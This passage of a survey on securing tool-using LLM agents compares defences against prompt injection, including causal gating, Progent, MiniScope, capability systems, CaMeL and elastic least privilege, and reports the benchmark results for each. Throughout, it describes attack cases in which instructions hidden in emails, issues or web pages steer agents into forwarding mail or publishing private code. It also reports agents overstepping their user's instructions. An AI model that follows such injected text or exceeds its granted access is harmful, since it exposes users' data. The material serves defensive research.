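1. It searches for the lowest-scoring path, meaning a sequence of tool calls that leads from the current state to the goal.
2. It takes the tools on that path that could run now.
3. It removes any medium-risk or high-risk tool whose authorization variables are missing from the state.
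4. If no tool remains, it offers the lowest-risk trusted tool that can establish a missing authorization, such as a request for the user's confirmation.
5. If no such tool exists, it offers nothing risky and asks for outside help.

The score in the first step adds up the costs of a path's tools and a penalty for their risk:

score = total cost + λ × total risk penalty

The penalty is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for medium and 4 for high. The operator chooses λ, which sets how many extra calls the scaffold will make to avoid risk. Suppose a task can be completed with either one high-risk call or five read-only calls. The high-risk path scores 1 + 4λ, the read-only path scores 5, and the scaffold picks the path with the lower score. At λ = 0 the high-risk path scores 1 and is picked. At λ = 1 the paths tie, and at Iyer and Babu's default of λ = 2 the high-risk path scores 9, so the scaffold picks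 the read-only path. The penalty affects only the choice between paths, and the authorization check in step 3 applies at every value of λ.

### Sending an email and summarizing one

In one of Iyer and Babu's examples, a user asks an agent to write and send a reply to Dana's email about the budget. The scaffold starts with two pieces of information, the mail folder and the sender's name.

| Facts in the state | Next tool on the path | Why `send_email` is or isn't available |
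|---|---|---|
| Folder and sender's name | `search_emails` | Nobody has confirmed the recipient |
| A matching email as well | `read_email` | Nobody has confirmed the recipient |
| The email's contents and a confirmed recipient as well | `create_draft` | The authorization exists, but there is no draft to send |
| A draft as well | `send_email` | The tool is on the path and authorized |

If the user asks only for a summary of Dana's email, the path includes searching, reading and summarizing, but not `send_email`. An instruction hidden in the email can't make the agent forward it, because the agent has no tool for sending anything.

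Under the published contracts, reading an email confirms the recipient in both tasks, so the path condition, not the authorization condition, keeps `send_email` hidden in the summary task. The authorization condition matters when a risky tool is on the shortest path and the agent could reach it too early.

Once `send_email` is available, the method doesn't check where the message goes. The state records that someone confirmed a recipient, but the model still fills in the address. Iyer and Babu say their method doesn't prevent bad tool arguments or any other misuse of an authorized tool.

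### Who may establish authorization

The check is reliable only if the facts it uses are reliable. Iyer and Babu therefore restrict authorization provenance, the record of who or what established that an action is permitted. They divide tools into trusted producers, such as user confirmations and checks run by the system, and content producers, which copy or summarize material that an outsider could have written. Only a trusted producer may establish an authorization variable. An attacker's text enters the state through content producers, so it can't authorize anything.

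Reading an email is an awkward case because the same call returns a stranger's text and confirms the recipient. Iyer and Babu count it as a trusted producer because the confirmation comes from verified metadata, not the body of the message. A real email tool would have to keep the metadata and the body separate in its code. Their contracts also let `read_email` establish approval to delete an email, which is harder to defend because reading a message doesn't show that its owner wants it deleted.

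A complexity score computed from untrusted text can't count as authorization under this rule. A scorer that reads a web page or an email is a content producer, however accurate it is, and experiments on model routers have shown that added text can raise a complexity score. A scorer that reads only the user's own words can't supply authorization either, because a request like "Delete the staging database" doesn't establish whether the developer who typed it is allowed to delete it.

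A single score is also unsuited to deciding which permissions to grant. Some permissions form a hierarchy, in which a broader one includes a narrower one, and *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MCP requires servers to take this into account. But permission to read payroll files doesn't include permission to send email, or vice versa, so there is no correct order in which a rising score should unlock them. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) similarly argues that authority doesn't vary along a single scale. It cites a study in which leading models, asked to infer the permissions for a task, left out some that the task required and granted others that it didn't use; raising or lowering a single score can't correct both errors at once.

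An estimate of the task can still be useful within limits that someone else has set. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines a classifier that reads the task with a ceiling on each role's access and a list of forbidden combinations. A wrong classification can then give the agent more access than the task needs, but not more than its role permits. Surapani and colleagues similarly let a risk score decide whether a permitted action requires an extra approval, but say it must not replace a fixed prohibition, such as a ban on sending personal data outside the company.

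### Results on RiskGate

Iyer and Babu tested the method on RiskGate, a benchmark they built with 182 tasks and 100 simulated tools for calendars, email and files. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looks useful at a point where nobody has authorized it. They wrote three injected instructions for each of these 80 tasks, for a total of 240 attacks.

The main experiment replaced the language model with a simple program that obeyed every injected instruction if the tool for it was visible, so no real model should do worse. The table counts medium-risk and high-risk tools as risky. Each step at which a risky tool is shown before it has been authorized counts as one unauthorized exposure for that tool.

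| Method | Tools it shows | Risky tools visible per step | Unauthorized exposures per task | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | Everything | 26.00 | 76.16 | 100% | 100% |
| Keyword | The ten that best match the request's words | 2.66 | 5.51 | 100% | 100% |
| State-aware | All that could run now | 1.51 | 3.11 | 75% | 100% |
| Causal filtering | The next on the shortest path | 0.20 | 0.11 | 25% | 100% |
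| Risk-Aware Causal Gating, λ = 0.5 | The next on the path, if authorized | 0.15 | 0 | 0% | 89% |
| Risk-Aware Causal Gating, λ = 2 | The next on the path, if authorized | 0.18 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

Most of the improvement comes from causal filtering, an earlier method by the same researchers that shows only the next necessary tool, without considering risk or authorization. It cut the attack success rate from 100% to 25%, and the authorization check reduced it to zero. Choosing tools by keyword hid about 90% of the risky tools but left every attack successful, because an attacker needs only one suitable tool to remain available.

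A method could also reach zero by blocking everything, so the researchers measured over-blocking, the share of tasks requiring a risky action that failed because the tool never appeared. Over-blocking was 0% at λ = 2. It rose to 50% at λ = 0.5 because the scaffold kept selecting a short path through a risky tool and then withholding that tool. Setting λ too low therefore makes the agent fail at legitimate work but doesn't make it easier to attack.

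Iyer and Babu then repeated the attacks with seven hosted models: Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-OSS 120B, and Amazon's Nova Premier, Nova Pro and Nova 2 Lite. Every model made the dangerous call in 25% of trials with causal filtering and in none with the authorization check. With the check, all seven also completed every task that required a risky action. The check raised average token use by about 17%, from 2,101 to 2,456 per task.

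The identical 25% for seven different models is the share of tasks (20 out of 80) in which causal filtering exposed the tool too early, so the models themselves contributed little to the result. The test also required the models to pick a tool wherever the hosting service allowed this, and a model that sees only the next tool on a path has little chance to decline it. The experiment confirms that a model can't call a tool it doesn't have, but it is weak evidence about how these models handle injections.

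The defence depends on injected text being unable to set the authorization variable. When the researchers let it do so in a further 240 trials, the attack success rate rose from zero to 25%, the same as for causal filtering, so the authorization check no longer added protection.

The researchers wrote RiskGate's tasks, risk labels and attacks themselves, and they call the lack of a test on an independent benchmark the most important gap. RiskGate also supplies each task's goal as a list of facts. A deployed scaffold would have to derive those facts from an ordinary sentence, and a mistake would change which tools lie on the path.

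### Three other conditions for wider access

AgenTRIM, Progent and MiniScope also restrict an agent while it works, but each sets a different condition for a risky action.

In *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026), the condition for tool access is a second model's approval. AgenTRIM first builds a verified list of an agent's tools by reading and running the agent's code, then labels each tool low-risk if it only reads and high-risk if it makes lasting changes. At each step, the agent's model proposes calls. If all of them are low-risk, every low-risk tool stays available. If all are high-risk, only the proposed tools stay available. If the proposal includes both kinds, the high-risk calls have to wait for a later step.

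This filter follows the model's proposals, so on its own it would give a misled model the tool it had just proposed. A judge, which is also a language model, guards against this by approving or rejecting each high-risk call. The judge receives a short summary of the task's progress but not the agent's reasoning. Another model writes that summary from the user's request, the calls made so far and their results. Those results can contain untrusted text, so the judge's approval wouldn't qualify as authorization under Iyer and Babu's provenance rule.

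*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that grants tool access according to a written policy. The policy's rules specify which tools the agent may call and with which arguments, and ordinary code blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request alone, before it has read any outside text, and may propose changes as results arrive. A solver, a program that settles questions of logic exactly, then compares the proposed policy with the current one. If the current policy already permits every call the new one would permit, the change narrows the agent's access and takes effect automatically. Any other change widens access and requires approval.

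Suppose a user asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, so the model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting. This change needs approval because it widens access. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow posting only to that user. One of the messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this misleads the model into proposing a rule that allows sending email, the solver classifies the change as a widening, and the approver can refuse it.

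*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) has the user authorize an agent's access to tools. It uses the scopes that services such as Gmail already publish under OAuth, a standard for giving one program limited access to an account in another. A scope is a named bundle of operations, and MiniScope places one scope above another in a hierarchy if it covers all of the other's operations. The agent submits a plan, and a solver finds the set of scopes with the lowest total weight that covers every call in the plan. Scopes that permit more operations have greater weight. The user can then refuse the request for these scopes or allow it once, for the current session or permanently.

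Computing the best set of scopes is worthwhile because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 operations are available through more than one branch of the hierarchy. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the scopes instead, proprietary models found the best set 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%. Which set is best depends on how the solver counts. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* points out that MiniScope's paper doesn't discuss whether there is only one best set. If the solver minimizes the number of operations, it selects a scope that permits two deletions over one that permits ten kinds of reading.

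The smallest set of permissions for a plan can also be too large for the task. If injected text adds a deletion to the plan, the solver correctly includes permission to delete, and the user has to notice the addition. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests required confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. People who approve nearly every prompt, as users of Anthropic's coding agent did, might miss a harmful one.

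### Results on AgentDojo

AgenTRIM and Progent both report results on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark that other researchers built. It simulates an office workspace, Slack, a bank and a travel service, with 70 tools, 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. It measures how often an agent completes the user's task and how often an instruction hidden in a tool's result succeeds.

With GPT-4o as the agent, AgenTRIM cut successful attacks from 24.3% to 2.3%. The agent completed 77.1% of ordinary tasks, up from 71.1%, but took about 1.85 times as long and cost twice as much. Most of the remaining successes came from one attack, an instruction to visit a particular website, which worked about half the time. The attack needs only a tool for reading web pages, which AgenTRIM labels low-risk and leaves available. Labelling every tool high-risk would put reading tools under the judge's control too, but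 in a separate test this substantially reduced the number of tasks the agent completed.

Progent, also tested with GPT-4o, cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by having the system approve every widening of access automatically. The guarantee that access never grows without approval therefore had no practical effect, and the low rate reflects how well the language model wrote the policies. Without updates, the first policy reduced the rate to 2.5%. When people reviewed the first policy and every widening, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates widened access, so reviewers would see few requests.

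*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile text in a tool's result may cause an update to loosen them. The solver ensures that an update can't loosen policies without approval, but automatic approval removes that protection.

The two systems' results don't show which is better. On the same benchmark, 24.3% and 39.9% of attacks succeeded against their undefended agents, so the test conditions must have differed. Betser and colleagues also took Progent's figures from another paper instead of running it. Attacks succeed less often against newer models even without a defence. Against Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% succeeded without a defence and 0.5% with Progent.

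A simpler defence on AgentDojo works much as a complexity router would if it set tool access. Before work begins, it asks a language model once which tools the task requires and removes the others. In Betser and colleagues' tests, this cut successful attacks to 4.6%, but the agent completed only 62.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 71.1% with every tool. Shi and colleagues attribute the filter's weakness to ignoring the arguments passed to tools. It must either remove a tool the task may need or allow every use of it.

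Helpful and hostile text are probably easier to tell apart in AgentDojo than they often are in practice. According to *StepGuard* (2026), a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, includes longer tasks and outside instructions that the agent is right to follow.

| System | What makes a risky action possible | What it controls | Main result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-Aware Causal Gating | The goal requires it and a trusted step has authorized it | Which tools are visible | Attacks on RiskGate at 0%, compared with 25% for causal filtering | Misuse of an authorized tool |
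| AgenTRIM | The model proposes it and a second model approves | Visible tools and each high-risk call | Attacks on AgentDojo down from 24.3% to 2.3% | Misuse of tools labelled low-risk |
| Progent | A policy rule permits it | Tools and their arguments | Attacks on AgentDojo down from 39.9% to 1.0% | Harm within the policy, and careless approvals |
| MiniScope | The user has granted a scope that covers it | Groups of operations in a service | 1–6% more delay; no attack benchmark | Misuse within a granted scope |

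### Why hiding a tool isn't enough

Iyer and Babu's guarantee requires that the agent can't call a hidden tool, even by name, and that no visible tool can do what a hidden tool does. If a scaffold hides `delete_file` but leaves a command shell, the agent can still delete files, so its authority, counted in pairs of operation and resource, hasn't changed.

A shell fits badly into a system of contracts because its effects depend on the command the model writes. If a developer labels it low-risk, it bypasses every authorization check, but if it is labeled high-risk, a single authorization gives the agent access to everything the shell can reach. The same is true of any tool that runs code.

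Broad credentials cause the same problem less visibly. Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested in 2025 with the minimum needed for the actions they offered, and found six connectors that requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised only reading, but its permissions covered 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra operations included changing and deleting messages. The model had no tool for deleting mail, but the credential allowed it, so only the software between the model and Gmail prevented deletion.

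In its guidance on agents, AWS warns against dropping the user's identity when an agent calls a service, because every call then runs with the agent's own permissions and the service can't apply the user's limits. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) recommends sandboxes and narrowly scoped tokens to counter ambient authority, but warns that narrow tokens take effort to manage and can complicate a workflow.

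A check's position between the model and the service determines what information it can use and which actions it can block. Surapani and colleagues compare six positions. A check beside the model can evaluate the proposed call in light of the task, but the agent bypasses it if there is another route to the tool. Progent has this gap when it runs as a proxy that relays calls between the agent and its outside tools, because calls to the agent's built-in tools don't pass through it. A sandbox can stop a command from wiping a disk, but it can't determine whether the user wanted a particular email sent. A check at the service is the hardest to avoid, but often the only information available there is which credential made the request. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend combining several of these checks.

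An operator who wants an agent to read the staging database but never delete it should first give the agent a credential without delete permission. The database will then reject a deletion from a named tool, a shell or a program the model has written, as long as the agent can't reach another credential that allows it. Hiding the delete tool as well prevents the model from making a call that would fail.

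## Capability designs: tying each permission to a specific object

A database credential without delete permission stops an agent from deleting records, but the agent may still read or change every table the credential covers. The agent picks a table by name, and text from outsiders can influence its choice. Capability designs attach each permission to one object, so an agent can act only on objects that someone has given it access to.

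According to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Levy's history of capability systems, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966 in a design for a computer that many users share. Each running program has a list of capabilities, each of which points to one object, such as a block of stored data, and records whether the program may read it, write to it or execute it. To use the object, the program gives the capability's position in the list. If the program refers to an entry that doesn't exist, or tries to write to something it may only read, the system suspends it and alerts the program that set up its list. The design was partly meant to help with debugging, by letting a programmer test faulty code without putting other files at risk.

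### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The story is about a compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run.

1. Tymshare kept the compiler in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. Engineers later made the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory.
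3. SYSX also contained BILL, the company's billing records.
4. A user ran the compiler and gave BILL as the name of the file for debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The system found that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and allowed it, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own permission for SYSX, and no way to specify which it was using. Hardy considers several fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare's engineers added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but other programs soon needed more than two,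 and the command didn't cover permissions for things other than files.

With capabilities, the compiler would hold a reference to STAT, and the user would pass it a reference to the output file. Each reference both identifies a file and permits writing to it. A user without a reference to BILL could not pass one to the compiler.

The same confusion occurs in the coding assistant from Parkinson and colleagues, whose token covers all of its user's repositories:

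| Hardy's compiler | The coding assistant |
|---|---|
| Permission to write anywhere in SYSX | A token for every repository the user can access |
| Granted in order to record statistics | Used for a summary of one repository's issues |
| A user supplies the name of a file | A stranger's issue directs the agent to other repositories |
| The compiler overwrites the billing records | The agent publishes private code |

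An agent is easier to confuse than the compiler was, because the compiler took only a file name from its user and always did the same thing with it, while a language model may take both the target and the operation from text written by a stranger.

Hardy points out that the debugging code was correct when it was written. It became dangerous when engineers widened the compiler's permissions for an unrelated purpose. A scaffold that adds a broad credential because a task looks complex can likewise make the agent's existing tools dangerous, if those tools can use the new credential.

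### A reference to one file and a general write tool

Suppose a user with 50 repositories asks an agent to read the open issues in one of them and update its roadmap file. The scaffold could give the agent a general tool for writing files or a reference to only the roadmap file.

| | General write tool | Reference to the roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| What the model fills in | Repository, file path and new text | New text |
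| What the scaffold supplies | A token for all 50 repositories | A reference that permits writing to this file |
| What a malicious issue could change | Any file in any of the repositories | The text of the roadmap |

Each option appears to the model as one tool, but Parkinson and colleagues count pairs of an operation and a resource. By that count, the reference adds one pair, while the general tool could add thousands. With the reference, a malicious issue could still lead the model to write something false in the roadmap.

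Either the user or a program acting on the user's request has to choose the file. A complexity score doesn't determine which file to choose, because a score of 7.3, for example, doesn't identify any file.

### Objections to capabilities

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) disputes three beliefs that had discouraged designers from using capabilities: that they are access control lists in another form, that they can't stop permissions from spreading, and that they can't be revoked.

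An access control list belongs to a resource and names the users who may use it. In a table with a row for each user and a column for each resource, an access control list is a column and a set of capabilities is a row. Although the two seem to contain the same information, Miller and colleagues argue that the table leaves out how programs refer to resources. With access lists, a program names a file and the system checks the program's permission separately, which is how the compiler came to use its own permission on a file name that someone else supplied. In practice, access lists also identify user accounts, while capability systems give each running program its own permissions. If one agent summarises issues and another repairs a build under the same account, an access list gives both the same permissions.

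The worry about spreading permissions goes back to a 1984 argument by Boebert. A program with low clearance saves its write permission in a file, and a program with high clearance reads it and uses it to leak secrets. Miller and colleagues answer that this attack works only if permissions can travel wherever data can. KeyKOS, an operating system Hardy worked on, keeps permissions separate from data, and a program can pass a capability only to a program it already has a capability to reach.

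This answer depends on how a scaffold stores its references, because everything a model passes on is text. Some systems represent a capability as a secret string of characters, and an access token or private link in a model's context works the same way. A misled model could copy the string into an email and give the recipient access. A scaffold can avoid this by keeping the real reference and showing the model only a label such as "file 2", which is useless to an outsider. Programs in Dennis and Van Horn's design used positions in a list in much the same way.

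Miller and colleagues don't claim that capabilities prevent every confused deputy problem. A program that tries every capability it holds until one works can still use one for the wrong purpose, so it must keep track of what each is for. Language models may be poor at this because the text they read can suggest a different purpose.

### Attenuation, revocation and sub-agents

Attenuation means passing on less authority than one holds. In Dennis and Van Horn's design, a program can grant an entry in its list to a program it has started, and remove some of the permissions first. For example, a program that can read and write a file can grant read-only access to it. It can't grant anything its own list doesn't cover. A separate command removes an entry from the other program's list.

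Later systems often had no such command, which encouraged the belief that capabilities are irrevocable. Miller and colleagues describe a solution that Redell published in 1974. To share a file, the owner hands over a reference to a forwarder, a small program that relays requests to the file, rather than a reference to the file itself. To withdraw access, the owner turns the forwarder off. This also cuts off anyone the recipient has passed the reference to, because they use the same forwarder.

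These two mechanisms suggest how to divide a complex task, such as the manager's request to compare four quarterly sales reports. EffGen would give every sub-agent the full set of tools. With attenuation, a coordinating agent could give each of four sub-agents read access to one report and let a fifth write a single overview. It would revoke each reference when that sub-agent finished, although this would not erase what the sub-agent had already read. The group would not gain authority that the coordinator lacked, however many agents it included.

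*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related design called AgentSandbox. A long-lived agent keeps the user's profile and starts a temporary agent for each task. A filter gives the temporary agent only the personal data the task requires, and the system shuts the agent down afterwards. An injected instruction that takes over a temporary agent therefore can't persist into the next task. But the filter's rules are prompts that the system revises by trial and error, so its limits are less firm than a list of references. A separate firewall with fixed rules checks all messages to and from outside services.

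### CaMeL's fixed plan and tagged data

A language model that holds only suitable references may still use one for an attacker's purpose. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, addresses this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on a design with two models that the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with a plan of three steps:

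1. Read the messages in a chat channel.
2. Extract Bob's email address from them.
3. Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

A privileged model writes the plan as a short program, based on the user's request and descriptions of the tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. When a step requires reading messages, the interpreter calls a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value. An instruction hidden in a message can't add a step to the plan, because the privileged model never receives the messages. If the plan contains branches, untrusted data can influence which one runs, but it can't add an operation.

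The hidden instruction could still lead the quarantined model to return the wrong address. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags on the call's arguments against a policy. A policy might block sending a message to an address that came from untrusted text, or sending a private document to someone who isn't permitted to read it.

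Debenedetti and colleagues call these tags capabilities, but the tags differ from Dennis and Van Horn's capabilities. A classical capability lets the program that holds it act on an object, whereas a CaMeL tag restricts where a piece of data may go and doesn't let a program open any file. The tags come mainly from research on information flow, which tracks how data moves through a program. The two techniques also cover different risks, since a reference to one mailbox doesn't record where a message's text came from, and a tag doesn't narrow the permissions of the token that the email tool uses.

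*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies gaps in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL tags variables only on the branch that runs, so it misses secrets revealed by a variable that stays unchanged. For example, if a program changes a variable only when an account balance is low, an unchanged variable reveals that the balance isn't low. CaMeL also doesn't track the loop in which it retries failed plans, so repeated refusals can reveal a secret piece by piece. The paper presents a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label, with computer-checked proofs that the labels limit what can leak. The proofs don't cover information that a program reveals by failing to finish.

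### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

CaMeL blocks attacks very effectively on AgentDojo, but in reruns by other researchers it also failed many ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw and Progent each completed 59. The comparison used an adapted version of CaMeL's released code, which may have lowered CaMeL's score.

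Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Their own agent, with tracking always on, completed about as many as CaMeL did without the checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. CaMeL also requires more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens under CaMeL as without a defence.

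Developers can avoid some of the failures with better documentation. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing that output, so it needs an exact description of its format. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't include one.

CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, catches some bad plans before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a diagram of possible states and checks this against rules about order, such as a rule that the agent must get a security team's approval before disconnecting any computer from the network. CaMeL would run a plan that lacks the approval step until it reached the disconnection, then block it. CaMeLoT rejects the plan at the start and returns the sequence of steps that breaks the rule, so that the model can write a better plan. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it can also reject safe plans.

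### CaMeL with several agents

CaMeL's protection can fail when agents delegate to one another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested a coordinator with two sub-agents, one for a database and one for notifications, all protected by CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and the database contained an injected instruction. The coordinator and the database agent both handled the instruction as data. But the coordinator included the summary in its written request to the notification agent, which treats the coordinator as its user. The notification agent planned an extra email that leaked the applicants' details.

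This is another confused deputy problem, in which text gains trust as it passes between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy of agents has this weakness if even one tool returns untrusted data. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and a set of values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The values keep their tags, and the sub-agent's planning model never receives them.

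The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among several sub-agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. The table shows the share that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

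On 112 industrial maintenance tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The average drop was 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the strongest models tested. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points across all models and 0.85 points for those two. None of these tests applied policies on data, so they measure only the effect of fixing the plan in advance.

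The strongest models lose the least from CaMeL, but they also seem to need it the least, since GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against relying on that result. The benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model, and in a large public competition, attackers succeeded at least some of the time against every leading model tested.

### Giving each step its own tool

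A simpler design, plan-then-execute, also fixes the plan before the agent reads outside text, but doesn't tag data. The guide *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, September 2025) recommends giving the part of the agent that carries out the plan only the tool for its current step. If the plan is to calculate a total and then email it, the agent has a calculator during the first step but can't send email. The planner may need no tools.

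A scaffold that would otherwise widen access when a task looks complex can instead change the agent's tools as the plan proceeds. The agent may use ten tools over a ten-step plan, but it never holds them all at once. The guide also recommends permanent limits based on the agent's role, so that a faulty plan can't grant tools outside that role.

As with Risk-Aware Causal Gating, restricting tools by step doesn't control where an email goes, and the message may contain malicious text from an earlier step. The guide therefore adds checks on tool results, sandboxes for code and human approval for irreversible actions. A reference to one recipient would solve part of the problem by removing the choice of recipient, just as the reference to the roadmap removed the choice of file.

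### Tasks that no plan foresees

The main objection to fixed plans is that agents often learn what a task requires only by doing it. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of the tasks that failed under CaMeL or multi-CaMeL failed because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent could add steps based on what it found. Fixed plans also hid some mistakes. When a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for similar ones, and the plan continued with the wrong data.

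One response is to plan for more possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes branches for what might appear, such as a cookie notice or a login page. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. About half of the steps in the computer-use plans never ran. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the strongest models kept up to 57% of their usual performance.

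That is better than the objection suggests for such unpredictable work, but still a large loss. The extra branches also give attackers more to exploit. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, fake notices on web pages steered the agent into branches that the planner had written for genuine notices. Policies on data help little here, because the same click can log a user in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

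Planning for more possibilities doesn't help when the instructions are in untrusted text, as when a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice requests. Foerster and colleagues consider this a fundamental limit of designs with two models. Willison quotes a 2025 paper in which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues openly accept the limit, describing designs that constrain agents and "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks".

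An agent could instead revise its plan as it goes. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend this for recovering from errors, but a planner that reads untrusted results before revising loses the protection of planning first. A system called Fides lets the planner choose one action at a time but hides untrusted results from it. Christodorescu and colleagues see more promise in policy languages precise enough for software to calculate how each new policy would change an agent's overall access.

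The objection applies much less to classical capabilities, which don't require a fixed plan. Dennis and Van Horn expected programs to gain and lose capabilities often while running. An agent that discovers it needs a second file can request a reference to it from a person or program that already holds one. The holder then decides whether to grant one kind of access to one file, which is easier to judge than whether the agent should have a general write tool.

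## Temporary extra access within fixed limits

The strongest argument for widening an agent's access during a task is that its needs change as it works. A coding agent can't list every permission it needs to fix a failing build until it has found the fault, and if it starts with narrow access, it keeps interrupting its user to ask for more.

### How carefully people approve requests

Claude Code asked before every file write and shell command by default when Anthropic introduced an alternative in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post by John Hughes from the same month, reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts, but gives no sample size, period or method. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the rate at 97%.

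A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of prompts concern harmless commands, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of them, and Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

A better test is whether people notice a dangerous request. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

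The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than they would at work. Anthropic published the study to support replacing the prompts with an automatic check. The stakes were equally low throughout a session, so they don't explain the decline, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a permission prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off. An agent that starts with narrow access can therefore end up with broad, permanent access because its user is tired of being asked.

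In auto mode, a classifier allows or blocks the riskier actions by judging whether the user authorized them. Its input includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not tool results or the agent's explanations. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. Anthropic found that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses the developers examined, it had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

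### A baseline, an envelope and a ceiling

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, a way to extend an agent's access without asking the user each time. The agent has little access by default, and any extra access uses up part of a budget. Their example is a coding assistant whose user maintains one public repository, contributes to another and owns 48 private ones.

| Part | What it does | In the example |
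|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Gives the agent access that it always holds, at no cost | Reading issues in the two public repositories |
| Envelope | Sets the most the agent can acquire unless its owner changes the policy | Reading and writing code in all 50 repositories, and proposing changes to them |
| Ceiling | Rules out certain operations and combinations at any price | Deletion, administrative changes and one combination of three properties |
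| Lease | Limits how long the agent can hold each extra permission | 60 minutes for reading, 20 for writing |
| Budget | Pays for extra access by the minute and refills over time | Up to 600 units, refilling at 5 a minute |

The agent's owner sets the envelope, and the organisation's security staff set the ceiling. A program outside the model, called the issuer, applies these limits and hands out short-lived credentials. When a lease ends, its credential stops working. Microsoft's reset at each run, by contrast, restores only the list of tools. The issuer also withdraws all extra access if the budget runs out. If the agent needs the same permission in task after task, an audit suggests that the owner add it to the baseline.

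### The Rule of Two and a session's history

The forbidden combination comes from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

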